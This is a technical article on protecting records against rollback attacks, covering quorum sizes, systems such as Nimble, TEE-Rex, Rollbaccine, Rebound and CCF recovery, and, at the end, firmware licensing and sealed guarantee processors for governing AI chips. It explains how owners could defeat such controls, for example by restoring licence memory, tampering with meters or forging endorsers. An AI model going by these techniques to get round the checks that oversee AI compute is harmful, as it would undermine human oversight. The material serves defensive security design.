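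The system also misses many bugs. MacDonald and colleagues tested it on 34 known bugs in Caliptra that its developers had fixed after the language models' training data ended. With Gemini 4 Argon it found 17, against 12 for the best simpler set-up. With the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash it found 10, against 7. The Flash agents that examined the source files had found 18, but the reviewing stages wrongly dismissed 8 of them. Results also vary between runs. Across five scans with the smaller model, 16 of 25 issues appeared in only one scan, so a clean result from a single scan is weak evidence that the code is safe.

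The projects' security goals include protection against rollback. Such agents might find a logical error like AMD's missing read if they had the source code and accounted for an attacker's ability to forge the unsigned answer. They would have had little chance of finding Winbond's leak. Mjolnir can report that code lacks a required defence against electrical disturbance, but it tests code only on development machines and never disturbs a physical chip.

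## Can several machines remember the latest state for one another?

A group of machines can replace a counter in a chip. Each member keeps the latest version number of the gate's records, and in some designs the records too. When the gate restarts, it gets the latest number from the group and rejects any older records. An attacker who restores only the gate's disk to an older state fails because the other machines still have the newer number. To succeed, the attacker has to reset enough of the group together.

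Members can keep the number in ordinary memory, which is fast and, unlike a chip's permanent memory, doesn't wear out. The gate can also move to another machine and keep using the same counter. However, this approach depends on a network and on the members not all failing at once. Most of the designs below run each member in a TEE, so the host can crash a member or restore its disk to an earlier state but can't change how its program works.

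### How many machines the group needs

To record a new version, the gate sends it to all *n* machines in the group and waits until *q* have confirmed it. After a restart, the gate requests the latest version from all of them, waits for *q* answers and takes the highest version. Each answer must cover a new random number so the host can't replay an old answer.

At most *f* machines are silent, because they have crashed or lost their connection. At most *r* have gone back to an old copy and give a number that is too low. The group size follows in four steps:

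1. The gate can't wait for more answers than will arrive, so *q* ≤ *n* − *f*.
2. The *q* machines that confirmed the latest version and the *q* that answer after the restart have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common.
3. Up to *r* of these common members may have old copies, and at least one must still have the latest version. So 2*q* − *n* ≥ *r* + 1.
4. The largest possible *q* is *n* − *f*. Putting this into step 3 gives *n* − 2*f* ≥ *r* + 1, or

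*n* ≥ 2*f* + *r* + 1.

If one machine may fail to answer while another has an old copy, the group needs four machines, and the gate waits for three answers. Suppose machines A, B and C confirm use 10 while D is still at 9. The attacker rolls B back to use 3, and A loses its connection. The gate receives 3, 10 and 9 from B, C and D, and correctly takes 10.

Three machines are not enough. If the gate waits for two answers, A and B might confirm use 10 while C is still at 9. After the same two faults, the gate gets the answers 3 and 9, accepts the records from use 9 and makes the tenth release again. If the gate instead waits for all three answers, one lost connection stops it.

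The number *r* includes every machine that has been rolled back and has not yet caught up. If an attacker rolls back one machine on Monday and another on Tuesday while the first is still behind, *r* is 2.

Published group sizes differ from this formula because they make different assumptions about restarts. In 2023, Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, in *RR*, defined a restart-rollback model, in which members follow their program correctly but may find an old copy on disk after a restart. A program in a TEE knows when it has just started, so a restarted member marks its answers as suspicious until it has checked its state with the others. In the letters used above, their standard group has

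*n* = max(*r*, *f*) + *f* + 1

members, which is three when *f* = *r* = 1. A write waits for two confirmations. A read waits for two answers if neither is suspicious and for all three otherwise. If one machine has just restarted and another is offline, the read stalls. Dinis and colleagues also give the condition for reads that never stall, and with that condition their equations yield 2*f* + *r* + 1, or four machines again.

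Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman prove that storage with fixed limits on faults is possible exactly when

*n* ≥ 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1.

Here *k* counts all faulty machines, whether they are lost for good or rolled back, and *b* counts the healthy machines that restart at some point with their data intact. With one faulty machine of either kind, the group needs four members if healthy machines may restart. If healthy machines never restart, three members are enough, because the gate can then ignore answers from any machine that has restarted.

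If one machine is lost and a different one is rolled back, *k* = 2 and the bound rises to six, because a rolled-back machine may also fall silent in the model, leaving two machines silent at once. The first formula also gives six for *f* = 2 and *r* = 1.

### A counter that signs each number once

Members that don't run in a TEE can do worse than return old data. A dishonest member could equivocate, meaning that it tells one machine it has stored record 10 and another that it hasn't. In *TrInc*, Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009) explain that a group needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* that behave arbitrarily, but only 2*f* + 1 if faulty members just stop. Earlier work on a system called A2M had traced the difference to equivocation, which A2M prevented with a trusted log in each machine.

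TrInc replaces the log with little more than a counter and a key, in a small device that can plug into a USB port. To send a message, a machine does the following:

1. It gives the device the message's hash and a new counter value.
2. The device checks that the new value is not lower than the current one.
3. The device signs the hash together with the old and new values, then moves the counter to the new value.
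4. The recipient checks the signature and confirms that the new value is higher than the old one.

The device can never sign two different messages for the same counter step. If the gate signed its log entries this way, two auditors could no longer receive different eighth entries that both looked valid. A gate restored to its seventh entry would fail when it tried to sign another eighth entry. Each statement also includes the counter's old value, so a step from 7 to 9 shows that no eighth entry exists.

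A machine can prove its counter's current value by asking for a signature without raising the counter. The two values in the signed statement are then equal, so recipients can't mistake it for a new message. The device keeps its latest few statements in a queue, so a machine that loses power after step 3 can fetch the one it missed. Each new counter gets an identity the device has never used, so nobody can delete a counter and restart it from zero.

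Other defences against equivocation use witnesses that compare what they received. Levin and colleagues calculate that in two such systems the extra traffic per message grows with the square of the number of witnesses, while TrInc's stays constant. They built TrInc on hardware available at the time and tried it in three systems, including BitTorrent, where users can download faster by lying about which parts of a file they have.

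TrInc reduces the number of machines a group needs, but each machine must still have a chip. TrInc also stores only hashes, so it can't restore a lost revocation list.

### Processors that help one another

In the ROTE paper, Matetic and colleagues argued that a single SGX machine can't prevent rollback efficiently, but the owner of several machines can enrol them to help one another. ROTE keeps the gate's counter in the protected memory of several enclaves, and the gate gets the value from the others after a restart. The researchers report that ROTE performs much better than designs that use a machine's own permanent memory.

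According to Dinis and colleagues, ROTE's protocol allows some members to be unavailable and others to return arbitrary answers. These members correspond to *f* and *r* respectively in the group-size formula, except that an arbitrary answer can be worse than an old one. Dinis and colleagues consider protection against arbitrary answers wasteful, because a working TEE already rules them out. But the extra overhead is worthwhile if an attacker breaks the TEE in a few members.

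Matetic and colleagues say an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. A site-wide power failure could have much the same effect, because ROTE keeps the counter only in volatile memory and, as Dinis and colleagues point out, loses it if all members restart at once.

### Clients that remember

A service's clients can also help keep track of its latest state. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* proposes a protocol called LCM, in which a program in a TEE numbers every request and each client stores a small, fixed amount of data about what it has seen. If the host restarts the program from an old copy, the program's history no longer matches the clients' data.

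A host could still run two copies of the gate and connect each client to only one of them. LCM doesn't prevent this, but it exposes the fork if a client from one group ever reaches the other copy, so the host must keep the two groups apart forever to hide it. Clients can detect the fork sooner if they compare their records through another channel.

LCM also notifies clients when a request is stable. A request is stable with respect to another client once that client has completed a later request. If a request is stable among more than half the clients, no conflicting request can also be stable among a majority, because any two majorities share a client. The gate could therefore hold back the item until the request is stable among a majority. But most of its clients would first have to complete later requests, which could take weeks at a gate that makes only ten releases.

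The protocol assumes that all clients are honest and trust one another. This assumption suits colleagues who share a database better than it suits the gate, where the person requesting a release may want an eleventh. Auditors would be better clients for the gate than the people who request releases.

In tests, a key-value store, which is a simple kind of database, ran in SGX with LCM at 72% to 98% of its speed without rollback protection. Unlike a hardware counter, LCM also keeps working when the program moves to another machine.

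### Restarted members under suspicion

Dinis and colleagues used their restart-rollback model to adapt two standard protocols for groups of machines. The first protocol stores a value that clients can read and overwrite. To write, a client requests the highest version number from the group, adds one and sends the new value to all members.

This is safe for a single gate but not for two copies of it, because both can read 9 and write 10. The protocol settles the tie by client number, so both writes succeed and each gate makes a tenth release. To prevent this, the group must read and update the count in one step. Their second protocol does this using a version of Paxos, a method by which machines agree on the order of operations.

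Dinis and colleagues made small changes to existing code, altering 24 lines and adding 28 for the Paxos version. They then compared both protocols with versions designed to tolerate arbitrary faults, setting *f* and *r* to 2.

| Operation | Restart-rollback version | Version for arbitrary faults |
|---|---|---|
| Read a stored value | 200,000 a second | 30,000 a second |
| Overwrite a stored value | 110,000 a second | 2,000 a second |
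| Read through Paxos or its counterpart | 200,000 a second | 160,000 a second |
| Update through Paxos or its counterpart | 65,000 a second | 20,000 a second |

No member restarted during these tests. In a separate test, reads became slower as more members restarted, because the client had to wait for more answers. The tests also used the smaller group, in which reads may stall. The larger group would need seven members for these settings, as many as the version for arbitrary faults.

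The same researchers built TEEMS, a service that keeps the encryption key and checksum of the latest version of each file while the encrypted files stay in ordinary cloud storage. They tested it with seven members, three in the client's data centre and four about 50 ms away. With no recent restarts, a read needed only the three nearby members, so it took about as long as without TEEMS. Writes needed five members and took about 100 ms, compared with 50 ms without TEEMS.

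### Nimble and the replacement of members

A group that runs for years has to replace members, and an attacker could try to exploit a replacement to restore an old state. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes a cloud service designed around this problem. Its trusted members, called endorsers, are small programs in TEEs. Each endorser holds in volatile memory only the last entry and the length of every customer's log. Ordinary cloud storage holds the full logs, and an untrusted coordinator passes messages between the parts.

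The gate would record its tenth use as follows:

1. The gate writes its new records, signed and numbered 10, to ordinary storage.
2. It sends their hash and the number 10 to Nimble.
3. Each endorser checks that the gate's log has nine entries, adds the new one and signs the result.
4. The gate waits for signatures from a majority of endorsers, then releases the item.

After a restart, the gate sends a random number, and a majority of endorsers sign it together with the end of the log. If the stored records are one step ahead of the log, the power failed before the log was updated, and the gate finishes that update. The endorsers hold a hash as well as a number, so an attacker can't swap in a different record 10, which a plain counter would allow. A second copy of the gate can't make another tenth release either, because step 3 fails once the log has ten entries.

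An endorser that crashes loses its memory and signing key and never returns, so it cannot come back with an old copy. This makes *r* zero and reduces the group to 2*f* + 1 members, or three if one may fail.

Nimble replaces the whole group at once, in three phases:

1. A majority of the old endorsers sign their final state and the list of new members, then erase their signing keys.
2. The new endorsers load the state that the coordinator gives them, but do not use it yet.
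3. Each new endorser checks that a majority of the old group has signed off, that a majority of the new group has loaded the same state, and that this state includes the longest version of every log. Only then does it start work.

The old group can't continue in secret, because only a minority of its endorsers still have keys. This also protects the gate if an attacker restores an old list of members in its settings, because those members can no longer produce a majority of signatures. The gate needs to store only a fixed identifier for the service, which every later group inherits.

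The service pauses while endorsers are being replaced. Angel and colleagues measured pauses of 0.8 seconds with 100,000 logs and 7.1 seconds with a million. A replacement also needs a majority of the old endorsers, so the operator must start one before too many have failed.

In normal use, three endorsers in separate Azure data centres handled about 50,000 requests a second, and 90% of requests took under 3.2 ms. That is at least nine times faster than the TPM increments Parno and colleagues measured. However, this set-up kept the full logs in one machine's memory. With replicated cloud storage, throughput fell to about 2,600 updates a second, and updates typically took 30 to 40 ms, with occasional delays of up to two seconds.

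Customers have to trust the code inside the TEEs, so Angel and colleagues kept Nimble's short. They count about 2,300 lines for Nimble, 1,100 for ROTE, 11,000 for TEEMS and 55,500 for CCF, Microsoft's ledger. Narrator, a 2022 system for cloud TEEs, has about 5,100. Angel and colleagues call these comparisons rough because the systems use different languages and libraries. Narrator's members can restart and rejoin, which ROTE's can't, but neither system can replace members. Angel and colleagues also had a program verifier check a safety proof of Nimble's core protocol, and they give a written proof sketch for replacing members.

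### How a restarted member can recover safely

Replacing a whole group after a few restarts is expensive. It would be simpler for a restarted member to ask the others for the latest state and carry on, but Keshavarzi and colleagues show that the obvious way of doing this is unsafe. Their example, applied to a gate with three members and a wait for two answers, goes like this:

1. The gate sends use 10 to A, B and C. C stores it and confirms.
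2. C restarts and loses its state. It asks A and B, which the message hasn't reached yet, and goes back to use 9.
3. B receives the message and confirms. The gate now has two confirmations and releases the item.
4. The gate restarts and asks A and C. Both answer 9, so the gate makes the tenth release again.

C's confirmation was true when C sent it but was no longer true when the gate relied on it. Dinis and colleagues outline a similar recovery method, in which a restarted member compares its state with the latest that the others report and then stops marking its answers as suspicious. The same sequence of events appears to defeat that method unless the protocol adds another check. It does not affect the four-member group derived at the start, because the gate always waits for three answers and at most one can be old.

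TEE-Rex, the protocol by Keshavarzi and colleagues, adds such a check. Each member has a number that goes up with each restart, and it stores the highest such number it has received for each other member. In the example, C restarts with number 2 and sends that number when it asks B for the state. B records the number and includes it in its own confirmation to the gate. The gate can then detect that C's confirmation came from before the restart, so it discards that confirmation and sends use 10 to C again.

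If C kept its restart number on disk, an attacker could roll that back too. Earlier designs used a trusted hardware counter for this number. In TEE-Rex, C retrieves the last number it announced from the other machines, adds one, and stores the result with them before it rejoins. The protocol therefore needs neither a trusted counter nor permanent storage.

TEE-Rex never returns stale data, no matter how many members restart, but it may stop. It needs *d* + *c* + 1 members, where *d* is the number that may be lost for good or keep crashing, and *c* is the number that may crash at all. Three members are enough if only one ever crashes. With four, one can be lost for good and the other three can restart as often as necessary, as long as any two crashes are at least 12 message delays apart.

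When nothing has crashed, each read or write in TEE-Rex takes four message delays, the same as in groups that tolerate only ordinary crashes. Like the first protocol by Dinis and colleagues, it lets clients read and overwrite a value but not in one step, so it can't by itself stop two copies of the gate from each making a tenth release.

### Copying the whole disk

All these designs require changes to the gate, or at least a new service for it to call. Rollbaccine, by Chu and colleagues, works beneath the file system and protects unmodified programs. It copies every disk write from the main machine to one or more backups, all running in TEEs. When a program forces a write to disk, Rollbaccine waits until the backups have received that write and all earlier ones. It copies other writes in the background, since an ordinary crash could lose those anyway. The gate forces each new count to disk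 before a release, so Rollbaccine would protect the count without any change to the gate's code.

After a crash, the main machine finds the most up-to-date member, copies that member's checksums, scans its own disk and replaces any block that doesn't match. The gate then continues from use 10 with its revocation list intact, so this is rollback resistance in the strict sense.

An attacker might fake a crash so that the operator starts a replacement while the original is still running. Rollbaccine therefore treats every restart as a change of membership. The restarted machine gets a new identity and joins a new group that excludes its old identity. CCF records which group is current. One CCF service can support many programs, but they all depend on it for recovery.

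By default, Rollbaccine uses *f* + 1 machines, so one backup protects against one failure. The program can't force further writes while the backup is down. An operator can use up to 2*f* + 1 machines to avoid such interruptions.

How much Rollbaccine slows a program depends on how often the program forces writes. With the PostgreSQL database, throughput fell by 15% and response times rose by 19%, the highest overhead in most of the tests. A simulated mail server that constantly forces writes lost 71% of its throughput, and response times rose to 2.7 times the original. Azure's own replicated disk slowed PostgreSQL more than Rollbaccine did, by 35%, and does not protect against rollback.

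Chu and colleagues also report that Rollbaccine was 208 times faster than Nimble for write-heavy work. They compared it with a version of the Hadoop file system that Angel and colleagues had spent three person-months adapting to Nimble. That version normally contacts Nimble once every 100 operations, which leaves the latest changes open to rollback for tens of milliseconds. Chu and colleagues tested it that way and with one contact per operation, which closes the gap but is slower. When Angel and colleagues ran their own tests with batches of 100, some file operations took two to three times as long as without Nimble, but most complete data-processing jobs took about the same time. The factor of 208 is therefore a poor guide for a gate that updates its records only a few times a day.

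### Signal's PIN counter

Signal, the messaging service, faces the same problem as the gate. Its users can back up encryption keys under a short PIN, and a program in a TEE limits the number of wrong guesses. Angel and colleagues point out that a dishonest cloud provider could bypass that limit with a rollback.

Chu and colleagues report that, to prevent this, Signal's key recovery system SVR3 uses a modified version of Raft, another protocol for keeping copies consistent. SVR3 also spreads trust over different hardware and cloud providers, so one dishonest provider or a flaw in one maker's processors should not be enough to expose a user's key.

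The gate's operator could do something similar by splitting the item's decryption key among three independent groups. Each group would count releases for itself and hand over its part at most ten times. As long as one group counted correctly, an attacker couldn't get an eleventh release by resetting the other two. But if any group stopped working, the gate would stop too.

### When the group fails together

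The group-size formula works only if the limits on *f* and *r* hold. If every member restarts at once, the outcome depends on where they keep their state.

| Design | Members needed if one may fail | If all members restart at once |
|---|---|---|
| Dinis and colleagues' Paxos version | 3, or 4 if reads must never stall | Continues from disk, but accepts old state if more than *r* disks are old |
| Nimble | 3 | Stops, because no endorser can return |
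| TEE-Rex | 3 if only one ever crashes, otherwise 4 | Stops, because no member has a state to share |
| Rollbaccine | 2, or 3 to avoid interruptions | Detects the rollback but can't recover |

Members that keep their state on disk survive a power failure, but an attacker who restores old copies of enough disks can roll back the whole group unnoticed. Members that keep their state only in memory stop when the power fails, and somebody has to decide how to restart them.

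An operator who controls all the members can reset them together, whatever the size of the group. Chu and colleagues argue that a cloud provider has little reason to do this to Rollbaccine, because the customer would notice the service had stopped. This argument doesn't apply to designs that accept the old state. Dinis and colleagues therefore advise setting *r* to at least the largest number of members that any one administrator controls.

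Three providers are not enough to follow this advice and also survive a provider's outage. If each runs *m* machines, one provider may roll back its *m* machines while another provider's *m* are offline, so the group needs 3*m* + 1 members but has only 3*m*. Adding machines at the same three providers doesn't help, but four providers with one machine each are enough.

A shared hardware flaw can defeat the protection even when independent operators run the machines. All the designs that rely on TEEs assume that the TEEs work, and Angel and colleagues explicitly leave out physical attacks. An attacker who stole an attestation key through an attack such as TEE.fail could run false endorsers outside any TEE, present them to the gate as Nimble's current group, and have them confirm any count. Using processors from different makers helps only if the gate requires signatures from more than one kind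 of processor.

The gate also needs a working connection to enough members. If a network failure splits the group, only a part with enough members can continue. An attacker who controls the gate's network can halt the gate by blocking its messages. A gate that has to work offline can't use a group, so it needs a counter in its own machine.

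## How can a legitimate restore be allowed?

A counter or a group of machines rejects old records no matter who restores them. But operators sometimes need to restore a backup because a disk has failed, an update has corrupted files or an administrator has made a mistake. A gate that checks only whether its records are current can't distinguish a legitimate restore from an attack.

Suppose the gate's log has 12 entries and its counter, which goes up by one per entry, reads 12. The last entry records a faulty new configuration that corrupts the gate's files. The latest backup dates from entry 5.

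| Record | In the backup (entry 5) | Before the failure (entry 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Working | Faulty |
| Use count | 3 | 7 |
| Revoked approvals | A | A, B and C |

If the operator does nothing, the gate stays halted. This prevents any extra release, but it also blocks releases to the three people who might still have had a valid request.

The operator could instead do an emergency reset by creating a new counter and accepting the backup as current. This would get the gate running again, but with seven releases left instead of three, so the total could reach 14, and approvals B and C would work again. If the operator started from empty records, the total could reach 17 and approval A would work again too. An attacker who can't lower the counter might therefore damage the files and wait for the operator to do the reset.

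### Rebound: going back as a step forward

In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke and colleagues argue that rollback protection must allow legitimate restores. Administrators often return to an earlier release when a new one crashes or has a security flaw, but earlier state continuity systems treat every such return as an attack. Burke and colleagues' alternative, Rebound, appeared in 2025 and was published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

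Adding a restore command to a forward-only system isn't enough. Such a system seals only its current state, so the list of available backups sits on untrusted storage with nothing to show that it is current. An attacker can give the administrator an old list with its genuine seal. If that list includes a version since withdrawn because of a flaw, the administrator might restore it.

Rebound sends every change through one trusted service, the reference monitor, which maintains three Merkle trees that can only grow:

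- The version catalogue holds the hash of every version of every protected object, such as a program or a configuration file.
- The snapshot registry gives names to sets of versions that belong together.
- The audit log records each requested change, the reason for it and the result.

The monitor hashes the three roots together into a single root,

*R* = H(*H*_catalogue ‖ *H*_registry ‖ *H*_log),

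and seals *R* with the current counter value. It checks old versions against the latest *R* as well, so an outdated list of backups fails the check.

Suppose version 12 of the gate's configuration is faulty and an administrator wants to return to version 5:

1. The monitor logs the request, including who made it and why.
2. It checks that the request has the approvals the policy demands, and that nobody has withdrawn version 5.
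3. It finds the hash of version 5 in the catalogue and checks it against the latest *R*.
4. It adds a version 13 with the same hash as version 5 and a note of where the contents came from.
5. It logs the completed restore, computes the new root and seals it with the number 13.
6. It stores the sealed root and then raises the counter to 13.

The restore brings back the contents of version 5 under a new, higher version number, and versions 6 to 12 remain in the record. An attacker who presents the original version 5 as current still fails, because its seal contains the old version number.

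The monitor withdraws a version by adding a permanent marker, called a tombstone, which makes the version ineligible for any later restore. The operator can then delete the version's contents to save space, while the catalogue still shows that the version existed.

Rebound's monitor also raises the counter by two after a crash, a precaution taken from Ariadne. If the counter read 12 before the crash and an attacker had captured an unfinished version 13, the counter now reads 14, so version 13 can never match it.

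### What Rebound relies on and what it costs

Rebound's guarantees depend on the TEE that runs the monitor, on standard cryptography and on a counter that never decreases, so a flaw in the device that holds the counter weakens Rebound. Burke and colleagues support their security claims with informal arguments, whereas Memoir has a machine-checked proof.

Rebound's evaluation used GitLab, a platform that builds and installs software, on confidential virtual machines with AMD's SEV-SNP. Building and deploying the SQLite database took about 230 seconds with Rebound and 220 without it. Two smaller programs took less than a second longer with Rebound. Restoring an earlier release took about 20 seconds, including less than one second added by Rebound.

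Individual updates are slower than in forward-only systems. Updating one object took about 0.4 seconds with an empty history and up to a second after 100 releases of 25 objects each, compared with 30 to 40 ms in Nimble. Burke and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the software library that maintains their trees. An auditor could check a single version in under 13 ms and reconstruct an object's full history in about 600 ms. These delays would hardly matter to a gate that makes ten releases. The experiments measured time and storage but did not include attacks.

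### Does the forward-only position still hold?

Rebound keeps the forward-only counter, so it differs from earlier designs less than it may seem to. An operator of a forward-only system could also save old contents under a new number, but such a system lacks a reliable way to choose those contents and to prove afterwards who restored them. This is a strong argument for using Rebound for programs and configuration files, which often need to be returned to earlier versions.

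The argument is much weaker for the use count, since there is never a good reason to lower it. If the gate has no command for restoring an old count, an insider can't misuse one. With Rebound, an authorised insider could restore the count from entry 5. The audit log would record who did it, but the gate would still make four releases too many.

Burke and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest safeguards such as requiring two of three people to approve. They leave the design of such policies to others, which the conference's reviewers listed as a concern.

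The gate's operator could use Rebound for the configuration but exclude the use count and revocation list from every restore. Tombstones could enforce the exclusion. Before each release, the gate would save the new count and withdraw all earlier versions. Only the gate's own program should be able to save a new count, because an insider could otherwise write a lower number as an ordinary update.

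### A safe restore of the gate

The gate can recover from the faulty configuration without giving anything away if a log server under different management still has all 12 entries. The operator restores the configuration from the backup and rebuilds the other records from the log:

1. The operator stops the gate and gets the backup and the server's log.
2. A recovery program checks the backup's signature. It then recalculates the hash chain from the backup's log head through entries 6 to 12, and confirms that the last entry has the same number as the counter.
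3. It starts from the backup's use count of 3 and adds the four releases in the later entries, which gives 7. It also adds B and C to the revocation list.
4. It keeps the backup's configuration and skips the faulty one from entry 12.
5. It writes entry 13, which describes the restore and names the people who approved it.
6. It signs the new records with the number 13, stores them and raises the counter to 13.

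The gate now has a working configuration, three releases left and three revoked approvals. The recovery program needs access to the gate's signing key, so it requires the same protection as the gate.

If several copies of the records survive and disagree, the operator can take the highest authentic use count and combine all the revocation lists. The result may be too strict if one copy includes a release that the gate never completed, but it can't restore a use or an approval that any surviving copy shows as used up or revoked.

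A restore can also cause problems by combining old and new records. Wu and colleagues warn that a restored system may keep the result of a security check while the file it checked returns to an earlier, unchecked version. Similarly, a restore could bring back an older version of the protected item, which the gate could then release on an approval meant for the newer one. Each approval should therefore include the hash of the version it approves.

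### When the log is lost too

If some log entries are missing, the counter still limits how many there can be. Let *L* be the number of the last surviving entry, *u* the use count at that point and *C* the counter's value. Any of the *C* − *L* missing entries might have been a release, so the safe count is

min(10, *u* + *C* − *L*).

If only entry 12 is missing, the count becomes 7 + 1 = 8. This wastes one release, because entry 12 was a configuration change. If only the backup survives, the count is 3 + 7 = 10 and the gate has no releases left. The formula requires a separate counter increment for every entry. If the gate batches its entries, the formula could count several releases as one.

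The counter also can't show which revocations the missing entries recorded. Unless staff have their own reliable list of revoked approvals, they should treat all existing approvals as revoked and issue new ones to people who still qualify.

If the counter is lost as well, the operator has no upper bound on the number of missing releases and should treat all ten uses as spent. In the example, this would block three legitimate releases. Treating all ten uses as unused could let out ten more copies of the item, which nobody could take back.

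The people in charge can still allow more releases, but they should do it by approving a new allowance of, say, three instead of resetting the old count to zero. If the gate never exceeded its first limit, the total then can't go above 13. The log also shows who accepted the higher limit.

### Who may approve a restore

Anyone who can approve a restore alone could also undo the gate's limit. Ripple Custody, Ripple's software for safeguarding digital assets, gives this responsibility to an operator registered in advance, who signs the information needed to rebuild the software's "anti-rewind file" if it is lost or damaged. Advance registration prevents attackers from appointing themselves during an emergency, but the operator's private key becomes a valuable target.

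Splitting the authority among several people reduces that risk. MarbleRun, a system for managing programs in TEEs, has a multi-party recovery option that gives each party its own recovery secret, according to Edgeless Systems. For the gate, no one who requests releases should hold a key.

A delay gives the other key holders and auditors time to object. The security firm Distrust recommends making backups easy but recovery slow, expensive and logistically complicated, so that recovery is also hard for an attacker. The gate could require signatures from three of five key holders and a public notice two days before the restore. The key holders should time the delay themselves, since a hostile host could change the gate's clock.

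### Recovery in Microsoft's ledger

CCF, Microsoft's ledger for TEEs, has a documented disaster procedure that uses both several key holders and a permanent record. The procedure is for when CCF has lost a majority of its machines. While a majority still works, CCF can replace individual machines, as Nimble can.

Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* describes the first phase, which the machines' operators carry out:

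1. They confirm that the service won't recover by itself and copy all surviving ledger files.
2. They start one or more machines in recovery mode. Each reads the public part of its ledger and reports the number of the last signed entry.
3. They choose the ledger with the highest number. In Microsoft's example, one ledger ends at entry 243 and another at 203, so the operators use the first.
4. The other machines join the new network. It has a new certificate, which the operators must distribute to all users.

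The members, who are the people or organisations that govern the service, carry out the second phase. According to Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares*, a member proposes the recovery and the others vote. The proposal names the service's old and new identities, so members can't accidentally approve the wrong network, and the ledger permanently shows when the identity changed.

The private part of the ledger stays encrypted until enough members submit their shares of a recovery key. The service's settings determine how many shares are needed, and the members who submit them don't have to be the ones who voted for the recovery. No new transactions can run while the machines restore the private data. Users can check how many times the service has gone through recovery.

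CCF doesn't guarantee that a recovered ledger is complete. Entry 244 may have existed only on machines that are now lost, or a dishonest operator may have withheld a longer ledger. Checking the signatures can't detect either case, because a shortened ledger is still valid. Users can tell from the new identity that the service may have gone back to an earlier state. A gate that stores its count in CCF should therefore halt when the identity changes and stay halted until someone has compared the recovered count with other evidence, such as the recipients' own records.

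Microsoft is withdrawing support for its hosted version of CCF on Azure and recommends that customers move to Azure confidential ledger.

### When the hardware is gone

The gate's records may survive when its counter is lost. Clearing the TPM deletes the counter, and a replacement board comes with a different TPM. The new TPM can't unseal keys that the old one sealed, so the operator needs to have arranged another way to recover them beforehand. Edgeless Systems describes the same problem for its database, EdgelessDB, whose master key can be unsealed only on the original processor. To move the database to another machine, the operator needs a recovery key defined in advance.

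After replacing the board, the key holders should check the new TPM's certificate and create a new counter. They then sign a log entry that identifies the TPM and the counter, and records the counter's starting value and the use count and revocation list from the log. If the new counter starts at 1 and the log is at entry 13, the gate adds 12 to the counter's value from then on.

The old board may still work, or someone may repair it, and with the old disk it could run a second gate whose records match its counter. If the key holders can still reach the old TPM, they should delete its counter. Otherwise, they need to give the new gate a different signing key and make sure nobody accepts the old one. A new signing key won't stop the old gate from releasing the item if that gate can decrypt it by itself, so it is safer to keep the decryption key with an outside service that can refuse the old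 gate.

A chip that protects a counter can also make a machine impossible to repair. While Werling and colleagues were testing a Framework laptop, a faulty supply voltage destroyed its flash chip. Normally they could have soldered in a new one, but the processor and the old chip shared a secret key that they didn't know. The Intel processor had already completed its factory set-up and would not accept a chip with a different key.

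Framework, which is known for repairable laptops, told the researchers it could only replace the entire board. They don't know whether the repair centres lacked the equipment to replace the chip or the firmware had no procedure for pairing a new one.

Without the pairing, an attacker could swap in a new chip whose counter starts at zero. A manufacturer could allow repairs by requiring its signature for each new pairing, but anyone who obtained the signing key could then reset the counter. An operator can't add such a procedure afterwards, so they should store the gate's log and recovery keys somewhere that doesn't depend on the gate's main board.

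## What would protect the records of an AI oversight or release system?

Suppose the release gate guards an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The gate now keeps a compute allowance and safety test results in addition to its use count, revocation list and log head. Published proposals for governing AI chips need similar records, and all depend on memory that the chip's owner can't return to an earlier state.

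### A licence that a chip can use only once

Offline licensing stops an AI chip from working unless a regulator has issued it an unused licence. Two reports proposed the idea in January 2024. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, then worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could install on existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days on a chip running at 1.5 GHz. The chip uses a licence as follows:

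1. It checks the signature and the chip's identity, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
2. It records the number in permanent memory.
3. It adds the licence's cycles to a meter and starts work.
4. It counts the meter down and halts at zero until it gets another licence.

The chip records the licence before using it, just as the gate must raise its counter before a release. A power cut erases the meter's value, and because the licence is already recorded, the owner loses whatever was left of it. To keep the remainder, the chip would need rewritable memory that outsiders can't write to.

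An owner who can restore an earlier copy of the memory used in step 2 can use one licence indefinitely. Petrie notes that signing the record doesn't prevent this, and suggests recording licences in spare fuses like those that hold a chip's version floor. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. At one fuse per licence, a hundred fuses would cover about two years of continuous work with eight-day licences, and less if power cuts wasted some. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days. But the regulator withdraws permission by not issuing new licences, so longer licences would let a chip keep working for longer after the regulator decided to stop it.

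A chip without protected memory can create a request containing a new random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. The chip then doesn't need to store a record of which licences it has used, but it can't start without the regulator's signature.

Petrie considers signed firmware, a version floor and protected permanent memory essential, unless the chip requests permission at every start. Attestation, several independent meters and tamper-evident packaging would also help. Petrie infers that Nvidia's H100 chip has all three essential features because its product brief mentions signed boot and rollback protection. The public documents don't show how much protected memory is free for licences.

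Petrie concedes that the firmware version is open to physical attack. An owner could tamper with the wires carrying the meter's signal or disable the mechanism that halts the chip, and the fuses would still hold the correct licence number. The defence is mainly economic, since the owner would have to repeat delicate work on thousands of chips. Comparing several meters would make the work harder, provided the chip discards the rest of its licence when their readings differ.

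Later policy proposals have taken up the idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that handles licensing and attestation to make smuggled chips less useful, but says such measures are not meant to give perfect security. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, recommended in 2025 that the US require continuous licensing, with tamper-resistant security modules, for chips that power frontier AI models.

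### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is a larger proposal that adds hardware to protect the records from the chip's owner. It describes an enclosure that holds an AI chip and a small "guarantee processor". The processor sits between the chip and the outside world, checks how the owner uses the chip and can block uses that break agreed rules. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing fuses inside it.

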